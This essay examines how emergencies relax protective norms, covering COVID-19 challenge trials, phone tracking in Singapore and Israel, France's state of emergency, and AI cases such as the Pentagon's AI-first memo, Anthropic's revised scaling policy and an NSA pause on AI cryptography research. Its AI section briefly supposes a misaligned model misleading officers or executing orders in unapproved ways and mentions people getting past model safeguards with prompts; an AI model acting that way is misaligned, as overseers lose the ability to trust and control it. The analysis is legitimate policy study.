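Eyal and colleagues insisted that their plan did not sacrifice volunteers' rights "on the altar of emergency response". The British study supports them on consent and review. The volunteers knew that researchers would infect them, and the review was more demanding than usual. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'*, call the review arguably one of the most thorough ethical assessments of any clinical study. They were defending their own research, but the special committee, the independent safety board and the year of follow-up are all on record.

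The one lapse was that the British study's public registration appeared only after the first volunteers had enrolled, although the WHO working group wanted every study registered in advance. Trender and colleagues attribute the delay partly to discussions with the medicines regulator, which decided that the study was not legally a clinical trial because it tested no medicine. The researchers made no material changes between settling the protocol and starting the study, so the late registration probably did little harm.

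Some people believed that researchers should infect volunteers only with diseases they could cure. The British study did not follow this principle, but earlier studies of dengue and colds suggest that it was a common precaution, not a firm rule.

The original proposal would have relaxed a different norm, the standard of evidence that protects people who later receive a vaccine. Regulators would have approved a vaccine for everyone after testing its protection on about 100 young people, with a larger study mainly for safety. Most recipients would never have agreed to take part in an experiment, so the volunteers' consent could not settle whether the lower standard was acceptable. Regulators never had to decide, because field trials produced results first.

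The pandemic made risky studies seem worthwhile, and the researchers responded by adding safeguards, so the COVID-19 challenge studies were not an emergency suspension of research ethics.

### The rules and proposals since 2024

In October 2024 the World Medical Association adopted a new version of the Declaration of Helsinki, its principles for medical research on people. In the new paragraph 8, the association accepts that new knowledge and treatments may be urgently needed in a public health emergency, but adds that it "remains essential to uphold the ethical principles in this Declaration" at such times. The previous version, from 2013, had no equivalent paragraph (Reiter 2024, *DoH2013 vs DoH2024*). The association held a meeting in Tokyo on research during emergencies as part of the revision.

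The Nuremberg Code contained no exception for emergencies. The Declaration of Helsinki now explicitly rules one out, so researchers can no longer argue that its principles were written only for ordinary times. It does not prohibit challenge trials, which can meet all of its conditions. But the World Medical Association cannot punish anyone who ignores the Declaration, so the new paragraph will protect people only where governments, funders and ethics committees enforce it.

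WHO issued new guidance on challenge studies in 2025, this time for public health emergencies in general. CIDRAP lists seven criteria, close to the eight from 2020 except that consultation and coordination are now combined. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies* explains that WHO expects researchers to propose such studies again and wants to settle the conditions beforehand. The guidance gives challenge trials a recognised place in emergency research without weakening consent or review.

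It is still unclear how much time challenge trials save. Regulators at the Singapore symposium in 2025 were willing to consider challenge results alongside other evidence, but agreed that for dengue these results could not yet replace large field trials. Speakers noted that regulators have only occasionally approved a vaccine based on challenge studies alone. If regulators take the same view in the next pandemic, a challenge trial could help researchers choose the most promising vaccines, but they would still have to wait for a field trial.

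Some countries are preparing for future pandemics. *A Canadian first* (Chin, September 2026) reported that researchers in Montreal and Halifax had begun exposing healthy volunteers to influenza, partly to build expertise for such emergencies. *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (Kestelyn, September 2026) studied health students in Ho Chi Minh City. The 242 who answered a survey cautiously supported challenge studies, and were more willing to take part if they could count on rescue treatment and long-term compensation for any harm.

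A British blueprint described by Clinical Trials Arena would have reviewers ask whether a proposed study is in the public interest and whether it meets other ethical requirements, such as informed consent and compensation. Its supporters hope quicker review will help Britain meet its pledge to produce vaccines and treatments within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. But the first COVID-19 challenge study took about a year from commission to first infection, and ethics review took up only part of that time. Even with trained staff and empty quarantine rooms ready, researchers would still have to grow the new virus, find a safe dose and give the vaccine time to work before they could expose anyone.

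## Pandemic tracking data and the dispute over whether emergency powers become permanent

In March 2020 Israel's security service began using phone records to work out where infected people had been and whom they had met. Unlike the volunteers in the challenge studies, the people it tracked had not agreed to be observed. The records were used for contact tracing, which means finding people who have been near an infected person so that they can isolate before they infect others. Interviewing patients is slow and depends on their memories, so many governments turned to phones. But police can use the same records to learn whom a citizen meets. Whether governments would stop collecting them after the pandemic became a test of an older claim that emergency powers tend to become permanent.

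### Singapore's promise

Singapore launched its tracing app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users were close by. It stored the encrypted records on the phone, deleted them after 25 days, and sent them to the health ministry only if the user tested positive. That June, the minister in charge told Parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, Balakrishnan, 2020).

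Balakrishnan was wrong about the law when he described TraceTogether data as protected from police use. On 4 January 2021, by which time 78% of residents had joined the programme, a junior minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them demand any data for a criminal investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Nobody had suspended a rule to give the police access, because they already had this power.

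In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error, and in February it rushed a bill through Parliament. According to the official summary, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), the police could now use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, and the government had to delete it after the pandemic. The new law protected users better than the old one, but less than Balakrishnan had promised when he urged them to join.

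The police had asked for the data once, over a murder in May 2020. Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (April 2022) says that they had not used it in any investigation since. The health ministry stopped uploading records from people's devices that month. In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government announced that it had deleted all personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except the data in the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) points out that deleting data from a server is more complicated than dragging a file to the bin, and calls for an audit. Without one, the public still has to rely on the government's word, which is now backed by a law.

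### Israel's security service

Israel could start contact tracing without an app because phone companies had been passing records of all Israelis' communications to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, for nearly two decades. The records included phones' locations but not what people said. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, the public learned of this database only in 2020, when a newspaper revealed it. Once the health ministry supplied an infected person's name, the Shin Bet could trace that person's movements over the previous two weeks and identify anyone who had been nearby for 15 minutes or more. The ministry then texted those people orders to quarantine.

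Israel's state comptroller later found that the first searches of tracking data, around 8 March 2020, had no legal basis. The government issued emergency regulations about a week after those searches. The Supreme Court threatened to halt the tracking unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up committees to oversee it, and the Knesset did so by the deadline. On 26 April, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), the court accepted that the speed of the outbreak had justified acting without a new law at first. But it held that urgency becomes a weaker justification as time passes, so the Knesset would have to pass a temporary law to allow any further tracking.

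The Knesset passed that law in July. It let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, provided there was no suitable alternative. The Shin Bet had to store the tracing data separately from its other files and delete it after a set period, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021).

The comptroller also examined whether the tracking worked. By early August 2020 the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 tested positive, or about one in 28. When health workers questioned patients instead, about one contact in four tested positive. Still, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that the Shin Bet located almost 30% of known cases, and phone records can identify contacts a patient could not name, such as a stranger on a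 bus. That was a good reason to use tracking alongside interviews, but not to neglect the interviews.

The legal safeguards were weaker than they looked. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains that the government renewed its 21-day authorisations almost automatically and put too little effort into a civilian alternative. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but the Knesset had dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and a constitutional rule extends laws that are due to expire around an election. This extended the law by several months without a vote to keep the tracking.

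On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court intervened again, leaving the law in place but ruling that from 14 March the government could use tracking only for patients who refused to cooperate with investigators. Several judges stressed how inaccurate tracking was. About 40% of the quarantine messages that officials re-examined were mistaken, some because the phones were on different floors of the same building. The judges wrote that after a year tracking was "no longer an unusual and short-term event, but a worrying practice" (Ynet).

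The law expired in July 2021. In late November, after the Omicron variant appeared, the government revived the tracking for five days under emergency regulations. The court allowed this because the period was short. But members of the Knesset from both sides opposed a new law, and the government let the regulations lapse on 2 December. The Shin Bet's policy was to delete tracing data after seven days, later 14, but the underlying database remained, which is why the government could restart the tracking quickly.

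### Records that stayed on the phone

Apple and Google, whose software runs almost all smartphones, offered health authorities a system that gave them much less information. Each phone broadcast random codes that changed frequently and kept a list of the codes it received from nearby phones. Users who tested positive could choose to share the codes their phones had broadcast. Other phones downloaded these codes, compared them with their lists and alerted their owners to any match. The system therefore didn't need a central record of who had met whom. The codes contained no names or locations, as Massachusetts explains in *About MassNotify*, a page about its version of the system.

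*The evolving ecosystem of COVID-19 contact tracing applications* (2021) compared 152 apps with published ethical guidelines. Many early apps did not meet the guidelines, while those released after Apple and Google published their system tended to comply better. The two companies probably deserve some credit, though later developers also had more time to read criticism of earlier apps.

Because the system protected privacy, officials could not call the people it warned or check whether they stayed at home. Singapore, which decided in June 2020 not to use the system, said that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. For any app to work, two people must both have it, their phones must detect each other, the infected person must get tested and report the result, and the other must act on the warning.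 If each of those six steps happens 80% of the time, all six happen only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Powers (2023), writing for an association of public health laboratories that helped run the American system, calls it a success in *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states*. According to 9to5Mac, it never became widely used, largely because states introduced it haphazardly.

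Most American states switched off exposure notification on 11 May 2023, the day the public health emergency ended, and Apple and Google turned off the underlying system that September. Apple notified iPhone users that their exposure data had been deleted automatically. In Europe, some national apps closed when the temporary laws behind them expired, and the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps* records that the last countries had left the shared network by February 2023.

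### France's state of emergency

All three tracing systems stopped once governments lost interest in tracing. France's experience with terrorism was different. Within hours of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. Officials could then search homes, put suspects under house arrest, close venues and dissolve associations without first going to a judge.

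On 14 July 2016 Hollande said that the emergency would lapse later that month, because keeping it indefinitely would mean France was "no longer a republic". A few hours later a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Prolonged Emergency State Threatens Rights* (2016), Hollande then asked for three more months, and parliament, at the urging of the opposition, gave him six. Parliament also amended the ordinary security code, tripling how long officials could keep some people under house arrest after they returned from areas where terrorist groups were active.

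In December parliament extended the emergency again, but limited house arrest to 12 months unless the highest administrative court approved more. By then 95 people were under house arrest, 37 of them for at least a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *France Emergency Renewal Risks Normalizing Extraordinary Powers* (2016).

After six extensions, France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had written its main powers into ordinary law. Some French lawyers stress that the new powers differ from those of 1955, so the law did not simply continue the emergency. Even so, officials could now use the new powers without declaring an emergency or asking parliament to prolong one.

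After bombings by the Provisional IRA in 1974, Britain's parliament passed a terrorism law in a single sitting. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called its powers "draconian". Deaths in the conflict had fallen sharply by 1977, but the Global Campus of Human Rights notes that emergency measures stayed in place until a permanent act replaced them in 2000.

### Whether powers ratchet upwards

The American economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet theory its best-known form in a 1987 book. He argued that government usually stays larger after a crisis than it would have been without one, partly because crises weaken people's faith in markets and make them more willing to accept a larger state.

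Economists have mostly tested this on public spending, with mixed results. American federal spending since 1800 seems to ratchet upwards after the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars. After adjustment for the cost of the wars and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the last, the effect remains only for the First World War and the Depression. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2011) examined nearly two centuries of data from Sweden and Britain and, as its title indicates, found no single explanation for long-run spending. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that economists misread him, since he never limited his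 theory to spending or claimed that the pattern held in every case. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the theory that emergency powers become permanent. They ask what mechanism would stop voters and politicians from removing a power they no longer wanted, and question whether a lasting increase in government power would necessarily be bad. They also dispute the claim that frightened people support excessive measures. Vermeule, quoted in History News Network's *Libertarian Panics*, argues that "panicked crowds may run in any direction", so the public may also overreact to the danger of government abuse. The two conclude that judges should nearly always defer to the government in an emergency.

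Emergency powers do not, as a general rule, become permanent. Israel's tracking ended twice, Singapore closed its tracking system, and some American states finished the pandemic with weaker emergency powers than before. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, voted in May 2021 to shorten their governor's emergency declarations.

But France does suggest how emergency powers can become permanent for some threats. A president who ends a terrorism emergency will take the blame for the next attack, while prolonging it carries little political risk. Moving the powers into ordinary law lets him announce the end of the emergency without giving them up. Pandemic restrictions burdened nearly everyone, and people could see when the danger had faded, so politicians gained more from ending them. Powers like house arrest seem more likely to last, because house arrest affected at most a few hundred people at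 any one time and few voters knew any of them.

The role of panic is harder to judge. Parliament doubled Hollande's request within a week of a massacre, which suggests fear, but legislators who had just learned that the threat was worse than expected might reasonably have voted the same way. Vermeule (2008) argues that the proper test is whether executives receive more power than rational legislators would give them, but nobody can observe how much rational legislators would give. Surveys offer some support for the panic theory. Vasilopoulos, McAvay and colleagues found in *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic* that people's commitment to civil liberties was very unstable, especially when they were afraid. In Israel, though, habit explains the repeated renewals better than panic, because the renewals continued after officials had evidence of the system's faults.

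### Three ways of thinking about the exception

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, expected each terrorist attack to bring a new round of repressive laws. He warned that even four or five attacks on the scale of 11 September over half a century would devastate civil liberties (Ackerman, 2004). He proposed making emergencies progressively harder to renew. A simple majority of the legislature could extend one for about two months, but the next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and any later ones 80%, so a fairly small minority could eventually end the emergency.

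This would have blocked some renewals, such as the House's renewal of Section 702 in April 2026, which won about 55% of the vote and would have failed at the 60% stage. It would probably have done less in France, where the opposition wanted a longer emergency than the president did. It also would not have prevented the 2017 law, which was ordinary legislation. A government that expected to need an 80% vote later would have even more reason to make its powers permanent while a simple majority was enough.

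Oren Gross, another legal scholar, worries that fitting emergency measures into the law corrupts the law. He would rather have officials break the law openly when they believe they must, then let the public decide whether to approve or punish them. The Shin Bet's first searches were illegal, but nobody announced this, and citizens could not judge the use of a database they had never heard of. The government made the tracking lawful instead of asking the public to forgive it. Openness is the most attractive part of Gross's proposal, but it is also the hardest to get from a security service. If Vasilopoulos and colleagues are right about fear, the public may also be much more forgiving soon after an attack than years later.

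The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks governments now routinely rule through powers once meant for emergencies. France is his best case. But *Contemporary states of exception and rule of law* argues that the French emergency was a special policing regime that overlapped with ordinary law, so it is misleading to treat the two as opposites. This weakens Agamben's view that emergency powers suspend the law, though it may make the outcome more worrying, because a power that fits into ordinary law attracts less attention. The powers that governments gave up are stronger evidence against his broader claim. He could cite the Shin Bet's database, which outlasted those powers, but it was already nearly 20 years old when the pandemic began.

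### Sunset clauses and emergency declarations in numbers

Sunset clauses end powers more often than their critics suppose. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) reports on a study of temporary laws in Israel and says that most of the laws it examined had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. These figures cover temporary laws in general, however, and security powers may be defended more strongly than most.

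A deadline also does not guarantee a serious debate. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and only 13 MPs attended the first debate in 2006 on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. Many emergency laws have no deadline at all. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses* found that 48% of the countries where the foundation works had no deadline in their COVID-19 emergency legislation. Emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 products lasted years after the public health emergency ended, partly because they had no deadline either.

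In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, were unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026). These findings do not show how long governments kept their emergency powers.

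Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) bears more directly on lasting damage. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, they found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the size of the effect depends on the method. An emergency may also be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble, since a leader who intends to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency.

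Evidence on the recovery from the pandemic is still patchy. ICNL's *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?* counted 175 countries that took emergency measures. Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022) reports that 25 US states still had active COVID-19 emergencies in February 2022, and that state supreme courts had ended the emergencies in Michigan and Wisconsin. Reason (2025) cites an index by which 87.4% of the world's population lost freedom between 2019 and 2022, and reports that economic freedom has begun to recover. Such indices combine many aspects of freedom, so they cannot show how many of the 175 countries still use their pandemic powers.

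### Limits in law and limits in the technology

Sunset clauses and promises to delete data work only if later legislatures let the powers end and later officials delete the data. Most authorities promised to delete tracing data at the end of the pandemic, but *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) points out that "end of the pandemic" is a vague term. In Singapore, the minister chose the date. The government kept people's registration details until early 2024, almost two years after it stopped collecting records from their devices, so that it could restart tracing quickly.

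Apple and Google's system relied much less on anyone's restraint. It had no central list of contacts that a minister could hand to the police, and police who seized a phone would find random codes instead of names. TraceTogether also kept its records on the phone and automatically deleted them after 25 days, but the government held the registration data needed to decrypt them, so access to the identities depended on policy. Balakrishnan explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021) that once the server deleted a user's registration, nobody could read the contact data that the user had exchanged with other devices.

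Technical limits have to be built in from the start, because it is too late to design a system without a central database once it has one. These limits can block good uses as well as bad ones, and may prevent a health ministry from finding out which gatherings spread the disease. They also depend on whoever controls the software. Apple and Google could have changed their limits with an update, and voters could not have removed the companies for it. But the update would have had to be installed on millions of phones, where outside experts might have noticed it, while the Israeli government needed only a cabinet decision to resume using the Shin Bet's database to trace the sick.

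## Appeals to urgency in AI development

When Israel began tracking phones and France declared its state of emergency, the danger was already present. People who appeal to urgency in AI mostly point to dangers they expect, such as a rival's breakthrough or a weapon that nobody has built yet. These claims are harder to check and support conflicting courses of action.

Some argue that holding back would achieve nothing except giving up the lead, because a careless company or a hostile state is about to build the same system. Others argue that people will die if AI is delayed, because it could speed up the search for cures. Both arguments favour relaxing safeguards. But people also invoke urgency to stop research, arguing that danger is so close that emergency restrictions must replace normal procedure.

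Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees reasons for both speed and caution. He trained as a biologist and went into AI hoping to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also says that companies must now "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

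### The Pentagon's wartime approach

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). In the memo, sent to the department's senior leaders and commanders, he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A poorly aligned model might mislead the officers who rely on it, or carry out an order in a way they would not have approved. The memo does not define the word, and Hegseth may have meant agreement between offices, as people in a bureaucracy often do. On either reading, he compares the size of two risks without giving evidence about either.

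He also orders staff to approach risk "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The barriers he lists include testing, certification and the approvals software needs to run on military networks. Many limits on military AI are set only by department policy, including the directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, and the memo's wording seems to let the board waive them. The memo does not require the board to publish its decisions.

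The memo calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but they need not count failures. The department's poor records after the Gulf War made it hard to determine how its unapproved drugs had affected soldiers. Without a record of AI failures, the department will also struggle to find out whether Hegseth was right about the risks of AI.

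The wartime approach has no end date. Hegseth expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", and by writing "as if" he conceded that he was not relying on an actual war. He could relax AI testing with only his own signature, whereas the emergency access to battlefield painkillers he sought six months later also depends on the health secretary and the FDA. Yet relaxing AI testing could endanger others just as much. One of the memo's projects would use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to an attack on a target. A mistake would put troops and nearby civilians most at risk.

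Hegseth repeated the message in a speech at SpaceX that month. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez), the department's own report of the speech, quotes him as saying that barriers to testing and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". A slow test can be an operational risk if it keeps a useful tool from soldiers who need it, but so can a system that nobody has tested properly. Hegseth also announced that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's Gemini on the department's AI platform.

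The memo caused a public dispute within weeks. It gave officials 180 days to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which already supplied the department, refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued in March. The supplier's terms of use were one of the few limits on military AI that the department could not waive by itself, though such terms are a poor substitute for law because a company can change them at any time.

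### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic has also changed its own safeguards because of competition. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework, which is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the policy's central promise was to pause the development and deployment of Anthropic's models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability.

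Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy's first major revision, which kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made other parts more flexible. For example, the company doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had missed the old three-month deadline by three days and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

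In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders, and brought the standard into force the same month. It explained that the main danger at the level the standard covers came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they were more likely to do with clever prompts than by stealing the model. This is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can find a plausible reason to change it shortly before it has to comply.

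Anthropic's promise to pause ended on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of an emergency it expected.

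Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement the same day. Tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed a low risk of helping someone make weapons, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

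Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It refused, and its openness about the change deserves some credit. But in the original policy, the company had already promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Such a promise matters only when keeping it is hard. Inconclusive tests do not justify dropping it either, since a precautionary rule is meant for cases where nobody is sure how dangerous something is. Anthropic says it had been applying its safeguards in such cases.

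The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company, but describes its fundamental design principle as flexibility. Anthropic replies, in effect, that it always called the policy a living document. That is true, but readers could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep its promise to pause even as it changed the details.

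Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither condition applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong safeguards, which may be when a pause is most needed.

The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must approve any decision to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger that others already create. This step is useful because that reasoning can be misleading. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe. Together they create a chance of about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If one of them stopped, the chance would fall only to about 7.8%, so each could truthfully say that it added less than two percentage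 points. All five could go ahead on that reasoning, and the public would face the full 9.6% risk.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. An April revision made clear that the company was free to pause even when no commitment required it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. The trust can now ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but fewer employees are guaranteed access to the complete versions. Anthropic has also twice rewritten its definition of when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, a threshold it says has "proven difficult to operationalize".

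Anthropic sets public goals instead of hard commitments and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal, building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that another goal is a policy on the pace of AI development.

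On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, but its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading proves little, and delaying a release is much easier than halting development. Still, Anthropic had said it could not promise to stop alone, yet it chose to delay this release by itself, and investors did not punish it. Because the delay is voluntary, the company can also end it whenever it likes.

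### OpenAI's clause and Europe's exception

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

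OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision in one respect, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met every condition. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could justify weakening its safeguards by citing the last company that had done so. Each would keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of the company it cited, but they could all end up close to the standard of the least careful developer.

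Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as some of those used in policing, hiring or critical infrastructure, must undergo a conformity assessment to check that they meet the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses them. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a particular system into use before the assessment is complete if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

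The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. Article 46 therefore delays the full check more than it lowers the standard. An emergency use authorization, by contrast, accepts weaker evidence that a drug works. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection services can start using a system first and ask for permission during or soon after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. American surveillance law has long had a similar procedure for emergency wiretaps.

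Article 46 is a fairly careful codified exception, though it sets no maximum period for the permission. It would not restrain a European version of Hegseth's memo, because the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Nobody knows yet how well the article will work, because companies and police forces have little to seek an exception from until the main duties for high-risk systems apply. Those duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most systems that are not part of another regulated product.

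### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also bypass normal procedure to slow AI down. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration privately asked them to pause this work. Among other concerns, intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

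VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to one of them, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November.

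The public first heard an official account on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to switch quickly. The reassurance and the advice to hurry are compatible because replacing encryption takes so long that people need to start well before an attack is possible.

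Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention the reported pause in this research, and they defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

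The pause affects two protective norms. The first is that cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it. Halting that work leaves everyone else relying on encryption that fewer people are testing. The second is that governments regulate through published rules that people can challenge. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, although he thinks its handling of the encryption problem was smart.

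Some secrecy is reasonable here, because publishing an attack before people can replace the encryption would expose their messages and bank accounts. Officials hid the plutonium injections, by contrast, mainly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. But the NSA is a poor judge of how much secrecy is enough, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American networks. According to the Reuters story, it is considering a rule that would let it see any significant finding first. That could help it warn the public, or let its own code-breakers use a weakness before anyone repaired it. Other proposals would require researchers to hold government security clearances and would limit what commercial users can do with AI models. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

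Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to control such research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the controls will fail because foreign companies will do the work instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The government tried to restrict the export and use of strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up. One of the Reuters sources added that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work if the government classified it.

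A short pause is easier to defend than an open-ended one. The obvious time to end this one is when the most important systems have moved to the new encryption, because the old weaknesses will then matter much less. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but no one has publicly announced an end date for the research pause.

### Who decides and what ends it

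| Measure | Who declares the emergency | Evidence | Who bears the risk | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo | The defense secretary | None in the memo | Troops and nearby civilians | Officials of the same department | No end stated |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | The company | Its own risk reports, partly redacted | The public | Its board and trust, with outside reviewers in some cases | The company's decision |
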